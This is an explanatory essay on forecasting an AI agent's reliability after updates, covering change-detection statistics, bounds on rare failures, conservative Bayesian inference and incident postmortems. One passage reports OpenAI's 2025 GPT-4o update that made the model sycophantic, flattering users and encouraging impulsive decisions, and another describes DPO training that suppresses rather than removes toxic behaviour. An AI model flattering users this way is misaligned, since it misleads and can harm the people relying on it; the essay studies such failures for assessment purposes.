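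If the failures come on the 10th and 20th tasks, 28 successes in 30 tasks raise the CUSUM score from zero to only 12, so none of these charts would raise an alarm. If both failures had come at the start, the score would have reached 28. Because a CUSUM alarm tends to come at the end of a lucky streak, the buyer should estimate the new rate from the tasks that follow rather than treat the alarm as a forecast.

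### Improvements that wear off

A fix can stop working. The model's supplier may release a new version that no longer follows the developers' instructions correctly, or a website the agent uses may change its layout. Customers may also start sending the agent more complicated refund requests once it handles refunds well.

A forecast for the next thousand tasks should allow for the chance that a fix stops working. Suppose a working fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking at each task, after which the agent's success rate returns to 80%. On average, the fix will last for about 63% of those tasks. The forecaster who gave a working fix a 30% prior probability should then lower the forecast from 91.5% to 87.3%. If the chance of breaking is 1 in 10,000, the forecast is 90.9%. Forecasts for the next thirty tasks would barely change in either case.

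The buyer can watch for a fall from 95% back to 80% with a second CUSUM chart that adds 8 points for a failure and subtracts 1 for a success. Reaching a Bayes factor of 20 takes roughly 21 tasks after a fall, compared with 32 after the original rise, because a failure is much more informative than a success.

### How people judge whether something has changed

People often have to make this judgement without doing the calculations. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how well they do it, using simulated urns of red and blue balls. Each trial began with a mostly red urn, and before every draw there was a chance that the computer would switch permanently to a mostly blue one. That chance ranged from 2% to 20% in the first experiment. The two urns were 60% and 40% red in the noisiest condition, and 90% and 10% red in the most precise. The participants knew all these numbers,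 so Massey and Wu could compare their answers with those given by Bayes' rule.

They predicted that people would give too much weight to the balls and too little to the urns and the chance of a switch, an error they call system neglect. People would then overreact most, or underreact least, when switches are rare and the balls are noisy evidence, and underreact most when switches are common and the balls are precise evidence.

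In the first experiment, 40 participants estimated the probability of a switch after each draw. They underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings. After a blue ball in the most unstable and precise setting, the typical estimate rose by 11.6 points when it should have risen by 23.1. In the most stable and noisy setting, it rose by 2.2 points instead of 5.6. The shortfall in points was larger in the first case, as they had predicted, but as a share of the correct change it was larger in the second. (Their fitted model of all the answers does support the prediction.)

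The second experiment is a cleaner test because Massey and Wu chose sequences for which the correct final probability was nearly the same in every setting, around 40%, 50% or 60%. The 32 participants tended to give probabilities that were too high in stable, noisy settings and too low in unstable, precise ones.

In the third experiment, 50 participants predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have switched to predicting blue once the blue urn was more likely than the red one. On average, they switched when the probability of the blue urn was 11% in the most stable and noisy setting, but waited until it was 90% in the most unstable and precise setting. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than Bayes' rule implied they should, so whether people overreact on average seems to depend on the task.

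A buyer who judges a rarely updated agent by a few dozen mixed tasks is in a stable, noisy setting and should worry about overreacting. If the developers replace the model every month and the buyer has hundreds of results, the buyer should worry more about ignoring a real change. Practice may not help much, since Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to detect change*, found that experience improved performance on average across 12 settings, but hardly at all in some of them.

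Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found a related pattern when nothing changes over time (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). They showed 500 people a card from one of two equally likely decks and asked which deck it came from. Participants overreacted when the card should have raised the probability of one deck from 50% to less than about 64%, and underreacted when the card should have raised it further. They treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong. The same pattern appeared in sports betting and stock-index options, where prices moved too much long before the outcome and too little close to it.

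Their fitted curve suggests that a forecaster who sees only the total, with its Bayes factor of 7.7, would treat it as about 4.5. One who watches the thirty tasks one at a time would end up with about 67, by giving each success slightly too much weight and each failure too little. The figure of 67 is probably too high, because it extrapolates the curve well beyond the experiment and because people who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards. Even so, the difference is a good reason to calculate the Bayes factor from the total instead of relying on an impression built up over thirty tasks.

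Outside the laboratory, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from forecasting tournaments in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020). The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while less skilled ones tended to repeat their first forecast or make occasional large changes. This is partly because people who made small updates started with better forecasts and so had less to correct, but updating often in small steps may also improve accuracy. In Scientific American, the researchers describe giving a random half of the participants an hour of training. Those participants then updated more often, in smaller steps, and were more accurate.

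Large updates can still be justified when forecasting AI reliability. A software release can change an agent's success rate overnight, whereas news about geopolitical questions mostly arrives in small pieces.

### The hot hand

Forecasters who know about these biases may overcorrect and dismiss every streak as luck, as psychologists did with basketball for about thirty years. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) had 26 college players take up to 100 shots each, from a distance where they would make about half. The players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses in a row. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the "hot hand", a spell of better shooting, was an illusion.

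*Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) found a flaw in the comparison. Suppose you flip a fair coin three times and record the share of heads among the flips that immediately follow a head. Two of the eight possible sequences have no such flip. In the other six, the shares are 0, 0, 0, ½, 1 and 1, which average 5/12 instead of 1/2. The average is too low because every sequence counts equally, even though three heads in a row contain two heads that follow a head and every other sequence contains at most one.

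The same bias affects a basketball player's record. A player who takes 100 shots, each with a 50% chance of going in, will on average appear to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the original data showed players shooting 13 percentage points better after three hits, a statistically significant difference.

Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) are more cautious in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*. After allowing for the number of players tested, they found clear evidence of streaks for only one of the 26, who made 16 shots in a row right after missing 15 out of 18. They also calculated that the existing experiments are too small to detect streaks of a realistic size. The data therefore don't establish whether most players have hot hands.

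A test for streaks in an agent's record can avoid Miller and Sanjurjo's bias by shuffling the results many times and checking how often the shuffled records are as streaky as the real one. A short record is usually too little evidence to settle whether the underlying rate has changed. If the example agent had scored 27 out of 30, the result wouldn't have been significant, since an 80% agent does at least that well 12% of the time. But a score of 27 is three times as probable for a 90% agent as for an 80% one, so it would still be evidence of an improvement.

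## What a run without failures says about rare failures

The example agent's two failures out of thirty might have been minor mistakes, such as a badly formatted reply. The buyer may worry much more about something the agent hasn't done, such as emailing one customer's personal details to another. Thirty tasks without such a leak are weak evidence that the agent won't cause one, because an agent that leaks details on 1 task in 1,000 would complete thirty tasks without a leak 97% of the time.

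If the update halved the leak rate to 1 in 2,000, the chance of a clean run would be 98.5%, so the Bayes factor in favour of that improvement would be only 1.015. Even if the update stopped leaks altogether, the factor would be only 1.03. Reaching a Bayes factor of 20 would take about 6,000 clean tasks if the update halved the rate, and about 3,000 if it stopped leaks altogether.

### The rule of three

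If the failure rate is p and tasks are independent, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound is 9.5% after thirty tasks without a failure and 0.3% after a thousand. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. As with the 4.4% for 28 out of 30, a 95% bound doesn't mean that the true failure rate has a 5% chance of being above it.

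The count n should include only tasks on which the failure could have happened. If the agent emails customers on one task in fifteen, thirty tasks give it only two chances to leak anything, and the upper bound on the leak rate is 78% per email. A buyer can learn much more by deliberately testing tasks that involve an email. A thousand of these without a leak would lower the bound to 0.3% per email, or 0.02% per task in ordinary use.

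Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, set out when this kind of stress testing is valid. Risky requests must be more common in the test than in use, and each type of request must be equally likely to cause a failure in both. The failure rate in use should then be no higher than in the test, unless the testers were wrong about which requests are risky.

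The chance that the next m tasks will also be clean is easy to calculate for a forecaster who started out treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k clean tasks, it is

(k + 1) / (k + m + 1)

When m equals k, this probability is just over one half. Thirty clean tasks give a 51% chance that the next thirty will all be clean, and a thousand give a 50% chance for the next thousand. After thirty clean tasks, the chance that the next thousand will all be clean is 3%.

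*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives figures that follow the same formula. It takes 4,602 requests without a failure to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 correctly. After that same run, confidence is 90% for the next 500 requests and 82% for the next 1,000.

These answers depend heavily on the prior. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to failure rates near 0 and near 100%. With it, after n clean tasks, the chance that the next n are also clean is about 71% instead of 50%. A run with no failures can't show which prior is better, because a system that fails once in 10,000 tasks and one that fails once in a million would each have a more than 90% chance of completing a thousand tasks cleanly.

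### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars are the best-known example of this problem. In the United States, human drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe (reported in Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). That distance is 3 divided by the human death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover it. Waymo, which had one of the largest test programmes, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles when Zhao and colleagues wrote.

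The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same for all 275 million miles, although developers update them constantly. And it leaves out what developers know from simulations, design reviews and tests of individual parts. Bayesian methods can use that knowledge, but they require a prior that covers failure rates as low as one in billions, and nobody has much basis for specifying that prior precisely.

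### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bishop and colleagues introduced a way around this in 2011, called conservative Bayesian inference. The forecaster states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method reports the worst conclusion consistent with them. Salako and colleagues break it into steps, which for the example agent would be:

1. Choose the quantity to forecast, such as the probability of a leak on the next task.
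2. Write down how probable the test results are at each failure rate. For n clean tasks, that is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. State the partial prior belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the leak rate is at most 1 in 1,000".
4. Consider every prior distribution that agrees with this statement.
5. Update each of them with the test results and report the worst forecast.

There are infinitely many priors to consider in step 4, but the worst one has a simple form. If the forecaster has confidence c that the rate is at most y, the worst prior puts probability c on exactly y, since that is as bad as the stated belief allows. It puts the other 1 − c on a single higher rate, z. After n clean tasks, the forecast is

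worst-case failure rate = [c × y(1 − y)ⁿ + (1 − c) × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [c × (1 − y)ⁿ + (1 − c) × (1 − z)ⁿ]

where z is whichever rate makes the result largest. With 90% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 and thirty clean tasks, z is 3.4% and the worst-case forecast is 0.23%. A leak rate of 20% would be worse for customers, but an agent that bad would produce thirty clean tasks only about once in 800 attempts, so the results almost rule it out. An agent with a 3.4% rate would manage it 35% of the time.

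The worst prior depends on the question. To find the lowest justifiable confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some target p, the forecaster puts the remaining 1 − c just above p instead of at z:

worst-case confidence = c(1 − y)ⁿ / [c(1 − y)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues show that using one question's worst prior to answer the other makes the result too optimistic.

They applied the confidence formula to the driving problem. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as humans. An assessor who starts out 10% confident that they are a hundred times safer needs 476 million miles.

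Most of the difference comes from the starting odds. The 69 million miles multiply the first assessor's odds by only 2.1, from 9 to 1 up to 19 to 1. The sceptic starts at 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171 to reach the same odds. The smaller mileage is therefore only as trustworthy as the first assessor's initial 90% confidence, and such confidence in a machine-learning system is hard to justify from its design alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it might come from a separate, simpler safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car.

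### When the new version is probably no worse

After an update, a forecaster may know a lot about the old version but little about the new one except that it is probably no worse. US regulators use similar reasoning for some new medical devices, which can qualify for simplified approval if they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much confidence in the new version's reliability such a belief can support.

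In their simplest case, the old system's failure rate is exactly p, and the assessor has confidence c that the new system's rate is no higher. If the belief is right, the worst possibility is that nothing has improved and the rate is still p. If it is wrong, the assessor has said nothing about how bad the new system might be, so the worst possibility is that it fails every time. The worst-case forecast before any tests is therefore

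c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this is 10.09%. An assessor who knows that the old system failed once in 1,000 tasks, and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse, still can't rule out an expected failure rate about a hundred times higher. Nearly all of that rate comes from the 10% chance that the new system is worse.

Clean tests reduce this number quickly, because a system that always fails can't pass even one. The worst-case formula above, with y set to the old failure rate, gives:

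| Clean tasks with the new version | 50% sure it is no worse | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 0.23% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 0.104% | 0.100% |

None of these forecasts can fall below 0.1%, however many clean tasks follow, because "no worse" includes "exactly the same" and the old rate was 0.1%. To get a lower forecast, the assessor has to give some probability to a much lower rate. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 90% sure that the new system is no worse, 99% sure that the old system's rate was at most 0.1%, and 50% sure that the old system had no faults at all. The worst-case forecast then falls to about 0.004% after 10,000 clean tasks. Few people would believe that a language model is faultless, but that belief is more plausible for a short program that checks every outgoing email address against the customer's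 account.

Choosing c is difficult. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where an assessor has quantified it. For bug fixes they suggest 50% as a cautious value, reasoning that programmers improve software more often than they make it worse. Salako and colleagues would use the record of how often similar fixes have reduced reliability. But for rare failures that record will usually be sparse, because most fixes that made leaks slightly more common will have gone unnoticed.

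### Why the old record can make a forecast too optimistic

Suppose the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, and uses the probability distribution for the old system's failure rate unchanged as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this can be optimistic after the new system runs without failures, even though the prior gives it no credit for being better.

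Suppose the old agent's leak rate was equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. A forecaster who uses these odds for the new agent expects a leak rate of 5%. After the new agent completes 100 tasks without a leak, a rate of 1 in 10 is almost impossible, so the forecast drops to 0.01%.

Suppose instead that the update would have reduced a leak rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, but would have left a rate of 1 in 10,000 unchanged. The new agent is no worse than the old one in either case, and its expected leak rate before any tests is only 0.5%. But an agent that leaks on 1 task in 100 has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a leak. After a clean run, the probability that the new agent has that rate is still 27%, and the forecast leak rate is 0.28%, about 27 times the supposedly cautious forecast.

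A run without failures can rule out a terrible system more easily than a mediocre one. If an update has turned a terrible system into a mediocre one, the system is safer, but a clean run is weaker evidence that it is good, because a mediocre system is more likely than a terrible one to produce such a run. The old system's distribution leaves out this possibility.

The error grows with the length of the clean run. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which the old system's failure rate has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean of 0.1%. Using that distribution as the new system's prior gives a forecast of 0.047% after 1,000 clean tasks, close to the worst case of 0.050%. After 100,000 clean tasks, the forecast is 0.0009%, and the worst case is about three times higher. The difference is negligible for a run of thirty tasks, so the error matters mainly for claims about very low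 failure rates.

### Worst cases and best estimates

One objection is that these worst-case bounds aren't forecasts. Someone who is 90% sure that an update did no harm doesn't put the other 10% on the agent leaking data on every task. If a harmful update would probably double the leak rate, the best estimate of that rate before any tests is about 0.11%, and the worst case of 10.09% is about ninety times too high. A forecaster who kept submitting worst cases would score badly under any sensible scoring rule. Littlewood and colleagues accept that their bounds can be too conservative to use directly.

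The objection is right about the forecast itself. The forecaster should estimate the expected number of leaks in the next thousand tasks with an ordinary Bayesian average, using realistic probabilities for how much harm or good an update does. But with no failures to learn from, that average depends mostly on the prior, and the worst case shows how much a different prior could change it. After thirty clean tasks, the best estimate is still about 1.1 leaks per thousand tasks, and the worst case is 2.3. If the buyer would deploy the agent in either case, the disagreement about priors doesn't matter. If 2.3 leaks would be unacceptable, the buyer needs more tests or a better argument for the prior.

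Littlewood and colleagues also suggest using the worst case to expose hidden assumptions. For example, developers might claim a leak rate of 0.05% after a thousand clean tasks because the new version is no worse than the old one. The table shows that this belief can't support any rate below 0.1%, even for someone certain of it. The developers must also be assuming that the update made leaks rarer, and the buyer can ask them why they think so.

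### How much of an old clean record carries over

Zhao and colleagues also asked how far an old version's failure-free miles can count toward a claim about its replacement. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death required by the assessor who started with 90% confidence in the engineering goal. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if 80% sure, about 170 million.

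The last figure is odd, since the old version needed only 69 million miles in total. It arises because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design but believes only that the new version is probably no worse. An assessor with independent evidence about the new design should include that evidence too.

A longer failure-free record for the old version can even lower confidence in the new one. Beyond a certain point, a longer record is mainly evidence that the old version was exceptionally good, which is compatible with the new one being worse than the old. It does not reduce the original doubt about the update.

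Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, found a similar limit when the car stays the same and the conditions change. In their example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer, when difficult situations make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. The assessor is 90% sure that the new season is no more dangerous. After 200 failure-free driving scenarios in the new season, the worst-case confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises it to 89.9%, where it levels off. They estimate that those 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones.

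The exact figures need some caution. Without any old scenarios, the two-point formula gives 82.7% instead of 84.4%, and the inputs are illustrative choices rather than measurements. The levelling off still makes sense, because you can't learn from winter driving whether summer is more dangerous.

### One failure in a long run

A single failure raises the 95% upper bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n. The developers will usually fix the cause. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright (1997) showing that it is then more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero, as many people would.

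Software with one failure in its record needs 9,229 requests in total to reach the earlier target of 99% confidence that the next 46 requests will succeed. If the count restarts after the fix, the software needs 4,602 requests without a failure, so if the failure came on the 100th request, the total is only 4,702. For a best estimate, the right number lies between these totals, depending on how likely the fix was to work. When Salako and Muhammad replaced the uniform prior with partial beliefs consistent with it, the requirement for one failure rose to between 52,000 and 63,000 requests.

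Knowing the type of failure can also change how much evidence an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. They compared assessors who know which type of failure occurred with assessors who know only the total number of failures. Knowing the type makes no difference when there are no failures. After one failure in about 900 billion decisions, an assessor who knows the type needs roughly 10 trillion more decisions without a failure to regain the same confidence, around a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only the total. If the assessor's prior beliefs set no minimum rate for each type of failure, no number of failure-free decisions is enough.

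Knowing more about a failure can make an assessor more demanding. Suppose that reliable agents leak data only by attaching the wrong file, never by using the wrong address. A single email to the wrong address would then be strong evidence that the agent isn't reliable. A log that records only "one leak" omits this evidence, so a forecast based on the log will be too optimistic. When a log is incomplete, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types consistent with it and using the worst result.

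Long clean runs can also mislead when failures come in clusters. An agent might work perfectly for months, then leak data on dozens of tasks in a row after a database error. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allowed for some doubt about whether test results are independent. In their worst-case analysis, clean results at first raise confidence in the system but can eventually lower it, because a very long clean run starts to look like one long quiet spell. Few buyers will have enough data to reach that point, but a thousand tasks spread over several months and many customers are still better evidence than a thousand similar tasks run in one afternoon.

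### Why early fixes overstate later progress

Developers often find several faults in a row and fix each one, and it is tempting to extend the resulting trend. Software engineers have built reliability growth models for this purpose since the 1970s. Jelinski and Moranda (1972) assumed that a program starts with N faults, that every fault causes failures at the same rate r, and that developers remove each fault perfectly once it shows itself. After i fixes, the failure rate is

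(N − i) × r

so every fix brings the same improvement.

Littlewood (1981) objected that some faults cause failures much more often than others. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so developers fix them first, and the ones that remain are mostly rare. In his model, the faults' individual rates follow a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which has a mean of a/b. After a total running time t and i fixes, the failure rate is

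(N − i) × a / (b + t)

The longer the remaining faults have gone without causing a failure, the less often they probably cause one, and the less there is to gain from fixing each fault.

Suppose the example agent's 20% failure rate comes from five common faults, which each spoil 3% of tasks, and fifty rare ones, which each spoil 0.1%. After every 100 tasks, the developers fix all the faults that have appeared. A common fault has a 95% chance of appearing in the first 100 tasks, but a rare one has less than a 10% chance. On average, the first round of fixes cuts the failure rate from 20% to 5.2%.

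A forecaster who assumes equal faults could explain this first round perfectly well with fifteen faults that each spoil 1.3% of tasks. Since each fault would then be equally likely to appear in any round, the next round should remove the same share of the failures as the first. The forecasts soon go wrong:

| Tasks completed | Actual failure rate | Equal-fault forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
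| 100 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 200 | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| 300 | 3.7% | 0.4% |

By the third round, the forecast is about ten times too low. The first round removed nearly all the common faults, but it takes about 700 tasks to find half of the rare ones and about 2,300 to find 90%. The first improvement was real and the agent should keep it, but it was a mistake to expect the next round of fixes to do as well.

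Both models also assume that fixes never do harm, which is a poor assumption for AI systems. Zhao and colleagues point out that a downward trend in failures doesn't mean every update is an improvement, especially when a system relies on machine learning. If the latest update greatly increased the failure rate, a growth model would keep predicting improvement until the next failure.

Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, which are occasions when a human driver takes over from the car. The models predicted future disengagements well, and the researchers recommend them for planning road tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe. A nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong. As the cars improve, drivers may also trust them more and pay less attention, so disengagements could fall partly because drivers are missing real dangers.

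Zhao and colleagues say a growth model could supply the prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference in a safety argument. Researchers would first have to confirm, on past data, that the model's 99% confidence bounds hold about 99% of the time. They have rarely tested growth models at such high confidence levels.

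## How knowing the cause of an improvement should change the forecast

The two-hypothesis forecast for the example agent relied on the success rate if the fix worked (95%) and the probability that it worked. Thirty results aren't enough to estimate either number, but both can come from knowing what caused the earlier failures. Suppose the developers read all 200 failures in the old record and traced 150 of them to one tool-call error. When the agent looked up an order, it sometimes sent the date in the wrong format and got nothing back. The update corrects the format. A causal explanation like this one identifies which cause of failure the update removed and how, and it makes testable predictions.

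### Three uses of an explanation

An explanation of why a system improved can give a forecaster more reason to believe the improvement is real, and can help them predict how large it will be and where it will hold. The forecaster needs separate evidence for each of these conclusions.

If the developers had announced only "various improvements", a forecaster might have given the update a 10% chance of working. After 28 successes out of 30, with a Bayes factor of 7.7, the forecast would be 86.9%. If they had announced a correction aimed at a known error, the forecaster might have started at 80%, and the same results would give a forecast of 94.5%. The developers' record is the best guide to this starting probability. If they have announced twenty fixes for errors they had traced, and the error did not recur after twelve of them, 60% is a reasonable starting point for the next one.

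Counting the failures caused by the date error gives a prediction of how much fixing it will help. The error caused 15 of the 20 percentage points of failure, so removing it should raise the success rate to 95%. That is slightly optimistic, because some of the affected tasks will still fail for another reason. On the 850 tasks without a date error, the agent failed 50 times, or 5.9%. If the 150 affected tasks fail at the same rate once the error is fixed, about nine of them will still fail and the success rate will be 94.1%. If they are harder than average and a fifth of them fail, it will be 92%. The count may also be imprecise. If the developers had read only 40 failures and found the date error in 30, the 95% interval for its share of all failures would run from 60% to 86%, and the predicted success rate would range from 92% to 97%.

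Now suppose all these tasks, old and new, came from the developers' test suite instead of from customers. The old agent also failed on 20% of customers' requests, but the date error caused only 5 of those 20 points, because most customers never mention a date. Removing it would raise the success rate in the field to 85%. A score of 950 out of 1,000 in the test wouldn't change that forecast, since it would only confirm that the date error is gone. A forecaster who isn't yet sure of this can calculate

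field forecast = old field success rate + (probability that the fix works × points of failure from this cause in the field × share of rescued tasks that then succeed)

A forecaster who started at 30% is 77% sure after the short run, so the field forecast is 80 + 0.77 × 5 × 0.94, or 83.6%.

The same fault can affect some users far more than others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and below 0.0004% on Google's. Even a perfect repair would have made almost no difference to a customer using Google's service.

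### Reading the failures that remain

The score of 28 out of 30 doesn't show why the agent failed the other two tasks. If the update did nothing, three-quarters of failures should still be date errors, so the chance that neither of the two is a date error is 0.25², or about 6%. If the update eliminated date errors, that chance is 100%. Finding that both failures had other causes therefore multiplies the Bayes factor by 16, from 7.7 to 123. The forecaster who started at 30% is now 98% sure that the fix worked, and the forecast for tasks like these rises from 91.5% to 94.7%. About sixteen more successes in a row would provide as much evidence as learning the causes of the two failures.

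If either failure is a date error, the update didn't remove the error completely, though it may have made it rarer.

The calculation depends on sorting the failures correctly by cause. A developer who hopes the fix worked may blame an ambiguous failure on something else, so whoever sorts the failures shouldn't know which version produced them. Enough of the tasks must also involve an order lookup to give the date error a chance to occur.

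Engineers who write safety arguments call such reasons for doubt defeaters. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds in their templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe: rebutting defeaters are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, and undercutting defeaters are reasons to doubt it. A date error in the new logs would rebut the claim that the error is gone, while finding that only three of the thirty tasks involved an order lookup would undercut it. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing defeaters into the argument and answering each one, because engineers often deal with them only implicitly.

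### Tests of a claimed cause

Explanations differ in how much testing they have survived, and a forecaster should give more weight to those that have survived more:

| Evidence for the explanation | What it adds | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A story told after the score changed | The cause is possible | Almost any update has a plausible story |
| Developers can reproduce the failure | The fault exists and can cause the failure | Another fault may cause most failures |
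| Failures return when developers restore the fault | Luck and the rest of the update don't explain the gain on those tasks | The gain may not extend to other tasks |
| The fix works on variants the developers never saw | The fix covers a general problem | Customers' tasks may fail for other reasons |
| The remaining failures match the prediction | The cause had about the effect the developers claimed | The update may have added a fault too rare to show yet |

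OpenAI's account of a bad update in 2025 is mostly an after-the-fact explanation. That April, an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began reversing the update three days after completing it. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The remedies planned in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* were equally general, including better training techniques and more guardrails.

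OpenAI gave a fuller explanation within a week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an "early assessment" and did not report testing it by retraining the model with one of the changes removed. The reversal had returned customers to an older model, whose reliability could be forecast from its own record. Forecasts for the next model trained on thumbs-up ratings would have to rely on the explanation, which was only a reasonable guess.

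Reproducing a failure is stronger evidence, but developers can reproduce one fault and miss a deeper one. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable next token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. The following August, its engineers traced the problem to rounding. Different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision, so the most probable token could differ between steps. The engineers reproduced the mismatch in a short program, fixed it, and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

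The mismatch was real, but the workaround had also hidden a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour could also change when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced it with an exact method. The replacement justifies more confidence than another patch would, because it works even if nobody knows every condition that triggers the bug. Anthropic confirmed the bug in one model, Claude Haiku 3.5. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, where it couldn't reproduce the bug, so a forecaster should expect less improvement there.

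A company can also find the causes before it knows how far the damage extends. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models ten minutes before announcing that it had identified the root causes.

### Taking the fault out and putting it back

Anthropic's April 2026 report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes another decline, this time in its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction. Engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the agent's instructions to see what each one did (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both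 Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic gives no margin of error for this drop, so it is a poor basis for forecasting how much customers will gain. It is still a good reason to remove the instruction, because removal was easy and seeing the drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

The company's staff couldn't reproduce the deleted-reasoning bug at first, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered. Meanwhile, users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints (Fortune, 2026). Failing to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, unless the developers are running the same version as their customers.

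Anthropic also tested one of its proposed safeguards by giving an automated code reviewer the changes that had introduced the bug. Given the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. The newer reviewer might therefore have prevented this failure, but one known bug isn't enough to estimate how many future bugs it will catch.

Ablation is harder when the fix is further training, because there is no single line to remove. Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside models, have looked for ways around this. In an early example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two texts. The model's average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic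 language fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Training left the neurons that promoted toxic words almost unchanged, but it shifted the signals that reached them, so they became less active. When Lee and colleagues made seven of these neurons ten times as sensitive, toxicity returned to 0.458. Because the training had bypassed the behaviour without removing it, a forecaster has reason to doubt that the improvement would survive further training or prompts designed to defeat it. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary prompts would restore the behaviour, because the researchers had to edit the model to restore it.

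Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later found, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, that quieter toxic neurons explained only a small part of the improvement. In the original versions of GPT-2 medium and three newer models, they set the 256 neurons most closely associated with toxicity to the activity levels that DPO would have given them. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. Most of the rest came from small shifts spread across many other neurons. Adjusting four much larger groups of neurons reproduced 85% to 121% of the effect, but this is less surprising than it sounds because they had chosen those groups for having reduced the toxicity signal.

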